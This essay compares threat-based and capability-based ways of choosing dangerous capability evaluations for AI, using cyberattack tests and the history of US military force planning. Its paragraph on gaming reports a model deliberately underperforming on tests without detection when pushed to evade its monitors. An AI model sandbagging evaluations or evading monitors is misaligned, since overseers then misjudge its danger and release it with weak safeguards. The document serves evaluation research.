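# Threat-Based and Capability-Based Design of Dangerous Capability Evaluations

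## The two designs and how to compare them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, or a model's ability to act and do AI research on its own. One tester might check whether a model can break into a replica of a company's network. Another might give biology novices an AI assistant and see whether they get further than novices who have only a search engine. Both tests measure ability. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as the ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether that ability leads to harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and how the output is filtered.

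Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced of their time, run these tests in-house. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, reports that most keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. Governments also run tests, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and so do specialist firms such as Irregular.

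Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model or train it further. Many have set capability thresholds in advance, levels of ability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. As *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts, OpenAI concluded that year from benchmarks and expert-led trials that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the protections, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. If such tests miss a danger, the developer releases the model with protections that are too weak, and a false alarm holds back a tool that defenders could have used.

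Evaluators cannot test for everything, and there are two ways to choose what to test. In threat-based design, they work back from specified threat scenarios to the tests. In capability-based design, they choose tests from a list of broad capability classes, such as finding software vulnerabilities or planning laboratory work, without specifying who would use the capability or how.

### One danger, two sets of tests

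A designer who works from threats begins with a threat scenario, which specifies an actor, a harmful outcome and the steps between them. For example, a criminal gang might want to break into a manufacturer's computer network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The gang has to pick a target, get a foothold through a deceptive email, stay unnoticed, spread from machine to machine, and then encrypt the files. The designer looks for the bottleneck, the step that most limits this particular gang. If its emails work but security software keeps catching it afterwards, the designer would build a test of evading security software with the tools and patience such a gang would have.

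Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this on a large scale in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past breaches, and identified seven typical attack chains, among them phishing, malware and attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. They split the chains into standard stages, from scouting the target to the attacker's final objective. To find the bottlenecks, they combined detailed timelines of real breaches with experts' estimates of what each stage had cost the attackers. Then they picked 50 challenges from a security firm's unpublished library, each aimed at one or more bottlenecks. They ultimately want to measure how much the model's help reduces the cost of an attack. An experimental version of Gemini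 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, and they judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That model is long out of date, but the same procedure can be used on any newer one.

A designer who works from capabilities starts with a list of skills that matter in many attacks, rather than with a particular attacker, and tests each skill at rising levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a suite of this kind, with small, well-defined tasks in three classes: network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. OpenAI's Critical threshold is also defined by capabilities. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Neither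 condition specifies an attacker, so both cover a gang, a foreign intelligence service and the model acting by itself.

The two designs can arrive at the same test. DeepMind's 50 challenges fell into three kinds, which match Irregular's three classes almost word for word. The designs differ in why the designer picks a challenge and how the score is read. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of the operational security tasks, which are about staying hidden, and on about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues mapped the 40% to the attack chain and concluded that the model could moderately help an intruder who is already inside and wants to stay there. Without the chain, the same 40% would be read only as a middling score on evasion.

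The designs also differ in what it takes to call a model safe. Under a threat-based design, a model that fails at the bottleneck leaves the attack about as hard as before, even if it does everything else well. Evaluators can therefore test only the bottleneck, but their conclusion depends on having chosen the right one. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck, but still helps a weapons maker in ways that nobody tested. A capability-based design needs no theory of the attacker, but after the tests someone has to decide how much skill is too much.

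### Four grounds of comparison

Coverage is the share of the dangers that matter which a set of tests could detect. Rodriguez and colleagues compared existing cyber tests with the full attack chain and found that the tests focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and little on evading detection or maintaining access, where they thought AI showed significant potential. A model could do badly on all the popular tests and still be useful to an intruder. Nobody can calculate coverage exactly, since that would require a complete list of dangers, so in practice one compares designs on dangers discovered later.

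A blind spot is a danger that a design leaves untested because nothing in its starting list points to it. Evaluators may know about a gap in coverage and lack the money to fill it, but they can't see a blind spot from inside the design. For example, evaluators usually test one model at a time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker could pair a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at execution to get past bottlenecks that would stop either alone. Adding more single-model tests would not cover this danger. It is also harder to show that a design has no blind spots than to promise it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that required the company to make a compelling case that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. The reviewers scored the precision of the method at 25%, partly because the policy did not explain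 how to make that case.

Gaming means shaping the scenarios, tests or results to get a wanted verdict. A company can do it by scoring a test in several ways and reporting only the score that suits it. Some developers guard against this by writing down their methods and scoring rules before they start, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that flaws in a test often surface only while it is running, which makes rigid rules awkward. A model can also game a test by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

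Another problem is requirement inflation, growth in the number or strictness of requirements beyond what a stated need justifies. In the plainest example, the Pentagon sized its forces in the 1990s for two large wars resembling the Gulf War. CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, found that four successive strategy reviews each added types and combinations of scenarios without providing a new baseline, and that the armed services used the additions to justify programs they already had. The counterpart in AI would be a test suite that grows after every scare and never shrinks. A close look at one set of bottlenecks can already take a couple of weeks, and developers may not have time for unnecessary tests before a launch. Requirement inflation is also hard to distinguish from improvement while it is happening, because adding tests is the obvious remedy for poor coverage.

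### Why military planning is a useful comparison

Force planning means deciding what size and kind of military to build for future wars. Planners can start from particular wars they expect to fight, or they can aim for abilities useful across many possible situations within a budget, which is called capabilities-based planning. *Threats or Capabilities?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld moved the Pentagon away from threats and toward capabilities in 2001, and how Robert Gates later steered it back toward specific, current dangers. The debate continues in Hoffman (2025), *The Next National Defense Strategy*, which criticizes proposals to bring back a two-war standard and suggests planning by mission instead.

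So one large institution has tried both methods on the same problem. Auditors and critics have examined the results, and the plans can be checked against real wars. AI testing has no comparable record yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first company frameworks to late 2023.

The biggest limit of the comparison is that planners choose what to buy for their own side, while evaluators measure an ability that other people might use, or that the model might use with nobody directing it. (OpenAI's safeguards for Astra had to cover both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself.) The versatility that makes an aircraft a good purchase is therefore a reason to worry when the ability is hacking.

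The incentives in AI testing are probably also the opposite of those in the military. An armed service benefits from a written requirement that only its favorite program can meet. A developer faces delay and expense when its model crosses a threshold, so the pressure is probably more often toward too few tests, or tests that are too lenient, than toward too many. This is a guess based on incentives, and it could be wrong where, for example, a testing firm sells more tests when the list grows.

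AI capabilities also change faster than military forces, which take decades to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and OpenAI's models, with their safeguards off, broke into it the first time the institute tried them. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to hold for a lot longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike a tank, a model may also underperform on purpose when it is tested.

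Evidence about how organizations behave when they write lists of requirements should carry over best from military planning to AI evaluation. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* suggests that rivalry between military services is likely to cause problems for any method of designing a force, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies would avoid similar internal rivalries. Evidence about which wars the planners should have foreseen carries over much less.

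### A largely false debate?

Some force planning experts think the choice between threats and capabilities is mostly an illusion. The best-known statement of this view is an essay by Kathleen Hicks, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published in December 2017. Hicks had led the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's main periodic strategy review, according to The Cipher Brief's *Kathleen Hicks*.

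In CSIS's *Bad Idea*, Hicks describes the Pentagon's two standard scenarios in the late 1990s, a North Korean invasion of the South and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Some analysts thought this too narrow and began to plan against a broader set, an approach that Paul Davis of the research institute RAND eventually named capabilities-based planning. They were still assessing threats, only more of them, and Hicks sees this wider range as the only difference between the methods. Events then proved the analysts right, as US forces spent years on counterinsurgency and the United States itself invaded Iraq. Hicks wanted planners to argue instead about how to divide money between gaps they can already see and needs that may appear later.

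Others share Hicks's view. Davis titled one section of a RAND monograph "A Red Herring: The Comparison to Threat-Based Planning". Colonel Troxell, writing about planning after the Cold War, called the split a false dichotomy and wanted to integrate the methods, while still defending the two-war standard. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum observes that analysts may start from a catastrophe and ask how a model could enable it, or start from a model's abilities and ask how they could lead to harm. It adds that effective work typically combines both.

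This is persuasive up to a point. But Hicks defines threat-based planning as planning for just two specific threats, and the essay itself points out that nobody defends that. One critic whom Hicks quotes wanted threat-based planning back for a more reasonable purpose, to give planners clear benchmarks. A planner can work out when the force is big enough for two wars, but this is much harder for fifty, so the number of wars changes the kind of answer the planner gets. AI testers can go further than planners and leave the scenario out of the test altogether. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative assessment, they check whether a new model scores below an older one that they already consider safe. Any thinking about threats happened earlier, when someone cleared the older model.

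The two designs are therefore more accurately treated as the ends of a range. Tests of network attack fall at several points along it, depending on how much their designers settle in advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without active defenders. Zero Energy is harder, and its designers settled less in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that they deliberately planted no route in. Neither simulation specifies a particular attacker, although *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a summary of a talk by Ghanem (2025), says that the needs of risk modeling inspired AISI's custom-built networks.

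| Test, from the threat end to the capability end | What the designers fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 50 challenges | Seven attack chains from real incidents, and their bottlenecks | How the model solves each challenge |
| AISI's The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network and a 32-step attack | Who attacks, and why |
| AISI's Zero Energy | A hardened company network | Who attacks, why, and by what route |
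| Irregular's small tasks | Three classes of skill | Who attacks, why, and how the skills would combine |

One piece of work can also cover several points on the range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes scores from two general hacking benchmarks and feeds them into nine models of specific kinds of attack. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimate what a given score would do to the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. In the simplest arithmetic, one multiplies these together:

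expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a model doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%. Expected harm triples, though each successful attack does no more damage than before. This calculation belongs to the threat-based end of the range of designs, while the benchmark score comes from the capability-based end. The least reliable step is the experts' translation of the score into inputs for the calculation.

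## What the logic of planning says about coverage

### From a few scenarios to a whole space of them

*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) sets out a method for planning forces without tying them to one or two imagined wars. Under the older approach, which Davis described as a trick that had worked for decades, planners chose one very demanding enemy and assumed that a force able to beat it could also handle lesser ones. This was reasonable with the Soviet Union, which was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It fails with smaller enemies, because a scenario that is hard in one respect is usually easy in another. A country that masses a huge army gives warning by doing so, and a force designed to meet that army may be too slow for a small attack that comes without warning. Davis found it ironic that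 the Pentagon was known for worst-case planning, since its scenarios assumed the worst about some things and were very optimistic about others.

Under Davis's method, planners start with a long list of conflicts, identified only by names such as "China attacks Taiwan". His own list has 15 and includes attacks on drug lords in Latin America. He valued the list mainly for broadening the imagination. For each conflict, the planners then vary the alliances, the amount of warning, each side's aims and strategy, the size of the forces and how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and technical assumptions such as how fast an army moves. This can produce thousands or even millions of cases. Davis calls the full set the scenario space.

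Next, the planners choose a mission that matters in many of these wars and test their options for it across the space. Davis's main example is using aircraft to stop an invading army within 100 kilometers, roughly the depth of Kuwait. The aircraft succeeded only when almost everything went well. In one successful case, the attackers' air defenses were out of action within a day, and the army advanced only 35 kilometers a day and gave up after losing 1,000 armored vehicles. The defenders also had the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters there from the start, each destroying at least four vehicles a day. If the air defenses hold out for five days instead, the army covers 175 kilometers before the aircraft can attack, and no number of extra aircraft can meet the goal.

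The planners end up with a map of where in the space each option succeeds, fails or might go either way. They use it to look for options that are flexible, adaptive and robust, which Davis (2007) made the watchwords of the approach in *Rethinking Defense Planning*. Roughly, a flexible force can take on different missions, an adaptive one can adjust when circumstances change, and a robust one can keep working after a bad surprise.

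The planners then have to choose within a budget. They score each option for different kinds of conflict and for other goals such as reassuring allies, weight the scores, and compare the total with the cost. In Davis's made-up example, a package of small bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2 out of 10, but the squadron costs twelve times as much. The planners also change the weights to see which options still rank high. Davis did not think a formula could settle the choice, because the weights depend on judgments that belong to senior officials.

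Davis included the budget in his definition of capabilities-based planning because he did not mean it as a plan to prepare for everything. Nobody, he wrote, seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against the abstract possibility of some threat, somewhere, sometime. He also kept specific scenarios, because people plan more seriously and have better ideas when they have a concrete war in mind. He objected to planners who treated an example as the specification. He left out abilities that the armed services would develop anyway, since he thought it would be silly for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to achieve air superiority.

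AI evaluators can borrow much of this. They could vary conditions such as who is using the model, with what tools and against which defenses. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) warns that seemingly minor details, such as code style or irrelevant information, can change a model's success rate. It recommends testing vulnerability discovery across different types of flaw, contexts and programming languages, so that uneven progress in AI does not surprise evaluators. It also recommends overlapping tests, since a capable model can fail a single test for some accidental reason.

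The method needs one change, though. A planner wants an option that works in most scenarios and may accept that it fails in a few unlikely ones, but an attacker can look for a scenario where the model works. Evaluators should therefore worry about a model that does very well in one realistic scenario and badly in almost all others, even though a planner would probably reject such a model as a weapon.

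Even a long list of scenarios can leave gaps. Davis noted that planners may never get around to uncomfortable scenarios, or may skip ones that policymakers have dismissed. During the Kosovo conflict, the US military believed it was not allowed to plan in detail for a ground invasion, even though the bombing might have failed. Planners know about gaps like these, but each design also produces blind spots, as a small example shows.

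### Which abilities, for which attacks

Suppose five abilities matter in computer attacks, and an evaluator working from threats lists two scenarios. In the first, a ransomware gang needs to write deceptive emails (A), stay hidden in a network (B) and spread from machine to machine (C). In the second, a data thief who has bought a password needs to stay hidden (B) and smuggle the data out (D). The evaluator leaves out a third scenario, in which an employee at a water plant wants to sabotage the pumps and needs to stay hidden (B) and control industrial machinery (E). A second evaluator, working from capabilities, lists A, B, C and E, but not D.

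| Ability | Gang (listed) | Data thief (listed) | Saboteur (unlisted) | Tests from scenarios | Tests from capability list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive emails | needs it | | | yes | yes |
| B: staying hidden | needs it | needs it | needs it | yes | yes |
| C: spreading | needs it | | | yes | yes |
| D: smuggling data out | | needs it | | yes | no |
| E: controlling machinery | | | needs it | no | yes |

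Both evaluators test four of the five abilities. The first doesn't test E, so a model that learned to control machinery would look no more dangerous than before. The second tests E but not D, even though data theft is a common crime.

The second evaluator also tests each ability separately, while the saboteur needs two at once. If a model stays hidden half the time and controls the pumps half the time, it might do both together half the time or never, and the separate scores are consistent with either. Testing every combination is impractical, since five abilities make 26 combinations of two or more, and twenty make over a million. Evaluators can use threat scenarios to pick the few combinations that an attacker would want.

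A scenario needs several abilities, and one ability can serve several scenarios. Ability B serves all three attackers in the table, so the first evaluator learns something about the saboteur by luck. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using this overlap deliberately, by splitting each danger into elements, monitoring the elements together and linking them to multiple threat scenarios. The scenarios then do not have to be perfect from the start.

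Evaluators can also check each list against the other. The second evaluator would have noticed that D was missing by considering the data thief, and the first would have asked who might want to control machinery after seeing E. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that works forward from what an AI system can do and backward from the possible harms.

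This check misses a danger only if both lists omit it. That can easily happen when the same people write both lists with the same picture of an attack in mind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk modeling" rather than "threat modeling" because "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. An evaluator who starts by listing attackers would probably miss those risks, and the harmful step might not look like a hacking skill either.

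### Why average scores mislead

Even with the right tests, a badly chosen summary can hide a danger. Suppose an attack has three steps and fails if any of them fails. Assume for now that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the attack is then the three chances multiplied together:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

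| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | All three steps | If the attacker can already do step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Model Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The models have the same average, but Y is almost twice as likely to complete the attack alone. A given improvement raises the average equally at any step, but it raises the chance of completing the whole chain most at the weakest step. If X improves from 0.20 to 0.25 at step 3, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.18 to 0.23. The same improvement at step 1 would raise it only to 0.19.

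An attacker who can already do the third step without help has a 0.90 chance of getting through the first two steps with X, compared with 0.49 with Y. X is now the more dangerous model, although its test scores haven't changed. Its weakness at the third step made it fairly harmless on its own, but this attacker doesn't need help with that step.

Evaluators therefore have to say whose bottleneck they are testing. For software developers who have no hacking background but work at critical infrastructure, such as a power company, Gekker and colleagues conclude that the critical capability is moving from one machine to another inside the network while still being able to run malicious code. General programming is not critical because these people can already program, and researching the target from outside is not critical because they work there. The list would be different for a foreign gang.

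They also discuss a hacking benchmark whose designers report two figures, the share of whole tasks that a model completes and its average success on the sub-tasks. They suggest using the first for worries about a model acting alone and the second for worries about a model helping people. The advice about the second figure is only partly right, because X and Y have the same average but one helps the attacker in the example far more than the other. An evaluator needs either the separate sub-task scores and a description of the person being helped, or a trial with real people.

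The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. If someone can try ten times before anyone notices, and the attempts are independent, X working alone has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and Y has a chance of over 98%. In practice a model may keep failing in the same way, so ten attempts probably help less than this. Still, a low score at the bottleneck means much less protection for a victim when attempts are easy to repeat.

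A bottleneck can also disappear if the attacker has another way to complete the step. Suppose X has a second technique for step 3 that works half the time, and the attacker can try both. The chance of getting through that step is then 0.20 + 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.60, and the chance for the whole attack rises from 0.18 to 0.54. An evaluator who tested only the first technique would badly underestimate X. Davis dealt with a similar problem by writing one of his requirements as "suppress or avoid air defenses", which left open whether to bomb them, fly stealth aircraft or fire from a distance. Evaluators could likewise define the bottleneck by what the attacker has to achieve.

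The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the arithmetic. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say it is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. Dropping the assumption can widen the gap between X and Y. X alone cannot exceed 0.20, the probability of its weakest step, while Y could reach 0.70 if it tended to succeed at all three steps in the same attempts. Modeling such links is laborious, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45.

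### Linking test results to risk

A Bayesian network is one way to keep track of these links. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to connect tests of AI models with cyber risk. They sketch one for phishing, in which the model's command of language and the company's email filter are among the factors that affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

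Their sketch is only an illustration, but a smaller version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a model writes expert-level phishing emails, and a 70% chance that the company's filter is up to date. The chance that an employee opens the email depends on both:

| | Old filter | Up-to-date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level emails | 0.50 | 0.20 |
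| Ordinary emails | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Weighting the four cases by how likely they are gives an overall chance of about 21% that an employee opens a malicious email written by the model. If a new test then establishes that the model writes at expert level, the figure rises to 29%. If the company also makes sure that its filter is up to date, the figure falls to 20%. The network can also be used to reason from an outcome to its cause. If an employee opens such an email, the chance that the model writes at expert level rises from 60% to 84%.

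This fits the many-to-many relation between abilities and scenarios. The same node for writing quality can feed into separate networks for ransomware, data theft and fraud, so one new test result updates the risk estimate in all three. Evaluators can also enter a capability that no model has yet, to see which scenarios it would make worse.

A shared node also accounts for some of the dependence between steps. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a strong hacker, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of three steps, or a weak one, with a 0.3 chance at each. The overall chance at any single step is 0.6, and multiplying three of those gives a 0.22 chance of completing all three. Calculating the strong and weak cases separately and then averaging them gives 0.38, so assuming independence underestimates the risk by more than 40%.

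The nine attack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are Bayesian networks of this kind. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the AI can solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. This is better than treating the steps as unrelated, but it still counts each step as a complete success or a complete failure.

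### Are the inputs only guesses?

Someone has to estimate the probabilities, and critics can fairly call those estimates guesses. Jackson and colleagues concede much of this in the thresholds paper. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts often disagree, and industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand. Above all, there is no standard method for turning an evaluation result into a probability.

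For example, in the nine-model study, nine cybersecurity experts each made up to 50 estimates of how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline without AI, giving a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard. Probability estimates from the language models that stood in for experts were within 6% of the humans' on average, but the humans estimated larger increases in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The study recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

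No one can check the results against past events either, as insurers do when they compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. The AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, and people build the risk models to prevent them.

Working without a network still involves guesses. A company that sets a capability threshold has also guessed where the danger begins, usually without writing down a probability that others could dispute. With a network, two experts who disagree about the total can look for the node where their estimates differ.

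Some guesses also matter much less than others, and an evaluator can find out which by varying them. For model X working alone, raising the chance of success at step 1 from 0.85 to 1 raises the chance of completing the attack only from 0.16 to 0.19. Raising the chance of success at step 3 from 0.10 to 0.40 raises the chance of completing the attack from 0.09 to 0.36. An evaluator with money for one additional careful test should spend it on step 3. Davis did much the same with his invading army when he varied the assumptions to see which decided the outcome.

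Rankings of defenses may also be reliable when the damage estimates behind them are not. As Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop paper, two risk models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same defenses highest, which would often be enough to decide what to do first. But a ranking is only as reliable as its assumptions about who is attacking. X and Y changed places when the attacker changed.

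The more serious problem is that the network leaves out some nodes, and changing the numbers on existing nodes cannot reveal the missing ones. The nine-model study found that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of its nine scenarios, but the researchers had included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also favored attacks that had been common in the past. Davis warned against relying on probabilities in a similar situation, since some wars are unlikely because the United States is prepared for them. Similarly, an attack may be rare because few people have the skill for it, and AI could enable more people to carry it out.

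As in the coverage example, an ability is missing here, because neither of the study's two benchmarks tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. The researchers had to assume that scores on hacking tasks give some indication of this ability, and they list the assumption as a limitation.

If the chosen scenarios are only a fraction of the possible ones, the total risk estimate will tend to be too low. The workshop paper says many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing defenses, and a high one is reason enough to act, but a low one is poor evidence that a model is safe, however carefully the experts chose their numbers.

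## The record of military planning from fixed scenarios

For about forty years the Pentagon planned its forces around a few chosen enemies. The wars that followed show how much a short list can leave out, but planners also lost some advantages when they moved away from it.

### One enemy as a yardstick

During the Cold War, American planners agreed on who the main enemy was. Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) note in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* that threat-based planning has been most popular in periods of such agreement. Planners could study Soviet forces and work out what it would take to defeat them, and so had a benchmark for how much military capability was enough.

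A benchmark can also restrain spending. Michael Fitzsimmons, a defense analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's scenarios, makes this point in a U.S. Army War College monograph, *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), using research by the political scientist Arnold Kanter. President Eisenhower relied mainly on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union because they cost less than large conventional forces. A service that wanted more conventional forces had to attack the whole strategy, so the defense secretary did not have to argue over each request. President Kennedy wanted to be able to answer many kinds of Soviet challenge, so every service could claim that its favorite program added flexibility, and the secretary had to refute these claims one at a time. Both presidents faced the same enemy, so naming an enemy was not enough to limit requests, and Eisenhower's secretaries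 also had a narrow rule about how to fight.

### The missile gap

Planning against a named enemy depends on knowing how strong the enemy is. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, and launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in such missiles. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird attribute this belief to Soviet secrecy and boasting, limited intelligence, biased analysis, and the real success of the Soviet tests.

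Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers rose quickly. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, American intelligence predicted in December 1957 that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype missiles ready by about mid-1959. Eight months later, analysts judged that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely, as the top-secret *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show.

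In 1961 analysts obtained much better evidence and cut their estimates sharply. The official estimate that June was still 50 to 100 launchers. A September memorandum, since published by the U.S. State Department, described this as probably too high. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961) gives the agencies' next estimate, which cut the number to between 10 and 25 and allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire from only a few launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and held to about 50.

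| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Military Wiki puts the true number at four, including prototypes. A wiki is not the best authority, but four fits the low end of the September estimate. If that is right, the CIA's 1960 forecast for the following year was almost forty times too high, and the Air Force's was fifty times too high. The errors were smaller for later years because the Soviets eventually built the missiles. A later estimate from the U.S. State Department's archive gives 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, so the Army and Navy's forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was perhaps a year early, while the Air Force's 700 was still more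 than three times too high.

The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, which operated America's own bombers and land-based missiles and had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. Self-interest may have raised its forecasts, but it can't explain everything, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and still forecast 150. Analysts had also filled gaps in the evidence with judgments about what Soviet leaders wanted. Even in September 1961, they still believed that the Soviets had wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They explained the small number by supposing that the Soviets had decided to wait for a less cumbersome missile.

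After 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. Bird and Bird add that the gap in missile programs actually favored the United States. The Soviet tests and Sputnik would probably have prompted some of this spending regardless of the forecasts. But to the extent that the programs were a response to missiles that did not exist, they were requirement inflation caused by a threat that planners had identified and quantified.

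But the same episode also shows an advantage of naming a threat. The forecasts were about something countable in a known country, so better intelligence could refute them, and it did after about four years. In the meantime, according to Military Wiki, General Curtis LeMay argued that the missing missiles were in areas that spy planes had not photographed. He had some basis for this, since even in September 1961 the agencies claimed good coverage of only "more than 50 percent" of the most likely areas. The evidence that refuted the forecasts also strongly supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

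### Two standard wars

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the threat against which the United States had sized its forces. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin set a new standard in his Bottom-Up Review: the United States had to be able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. In *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, Cohen (2018) calls it the most influential defense review of the post-Cold War period. Aspin's staff used the two invasions that Hicks describes, in Korea and the Gulf, as illustrations. They roughly estimated the forces needed to win one war, to win one while holding the enemy back in the other, to win both, and to win both while running a smaller operation. Aspin settled on ten active Army divisions, 11 active aircraft carriers and 13 active Air Force fighter wings, all fewer than under the previous plan.

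The standard was simple, but it was harder to tell whether a given force met it. In 1992 General Colin Powell, then the country's top military officer, testified that the larger force of the previous plan could fight two such wars only with great difficulty. The next review, in 1997, kept the two wars but cut the active Army by 3% and the active Air Force by 8%. Unless the enemies had weakened or American forces had improved a great deal, the same two wars could not have justified all of these force sizes. Critics at the time suspected that Aspin had started from the budget and worked backward.

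The operations of the 1990s were quite different from the two scenarios. US troops went to Somalia, Haiti and the Balkans, and the Air Force patrolled the skies over Iraq for years. Cohen notes that the two-war standard accounted for none of this, although Joint Staff analyses found that such long, low-intensity operations made up most of the demand on the force. A military able to win two large wars had enough troops in total for the small operations, but these operations wore out particular kinds of unit that were scarce and in constant demand. The two-war standard did not reveal this shortage because it measured only total size.

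Planners had also taken one of their two wars from recent experience. At Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing for defense secretary in March 1989, he and the senators discussed various threats but nobody mentioned Iraq, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the standard Gulf scenario of the 1990s was a repeat of that war, which officials had failed to foresee. Mazarr and colleagues list the tendency to follow recent experience and current fears among the weaknesses of threat-based planning.

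The magazine's evidence from the Gulf War doesn't quite support its case for building broad capabilities. Cheney won the war with weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, from programs that Harold Brown had started as defense secretary in the late 1970s. But the magazine dates the era of threat-based planning from 1961 to 2001, so Brown started these programs during that era. Forces that planners build for one enemy can turn out to work against another. The magazine also attributes surprises such as Kosovo, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban to fixation on specific enemies. The last two came after the Pentagon had switched to capabilities-based planning, so they count at least as much against that method.

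Officials knew by 1997 that the two-war standard was a poor fit. They considered replacing it in that year's review, but every alternative would have helped some services and hurt others, so they kept it and added a sentence about smaller operations. The defense secretary said publicly that the standard signaled resolve to friends and foes. The services and their allies in Congress had also found it useful as a "floor" under their budgets. By then the standard survived more because it protected their spending than because it was accurate, so it is an example of gaming as well as of poor coverage.

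### A shared library of scenarios

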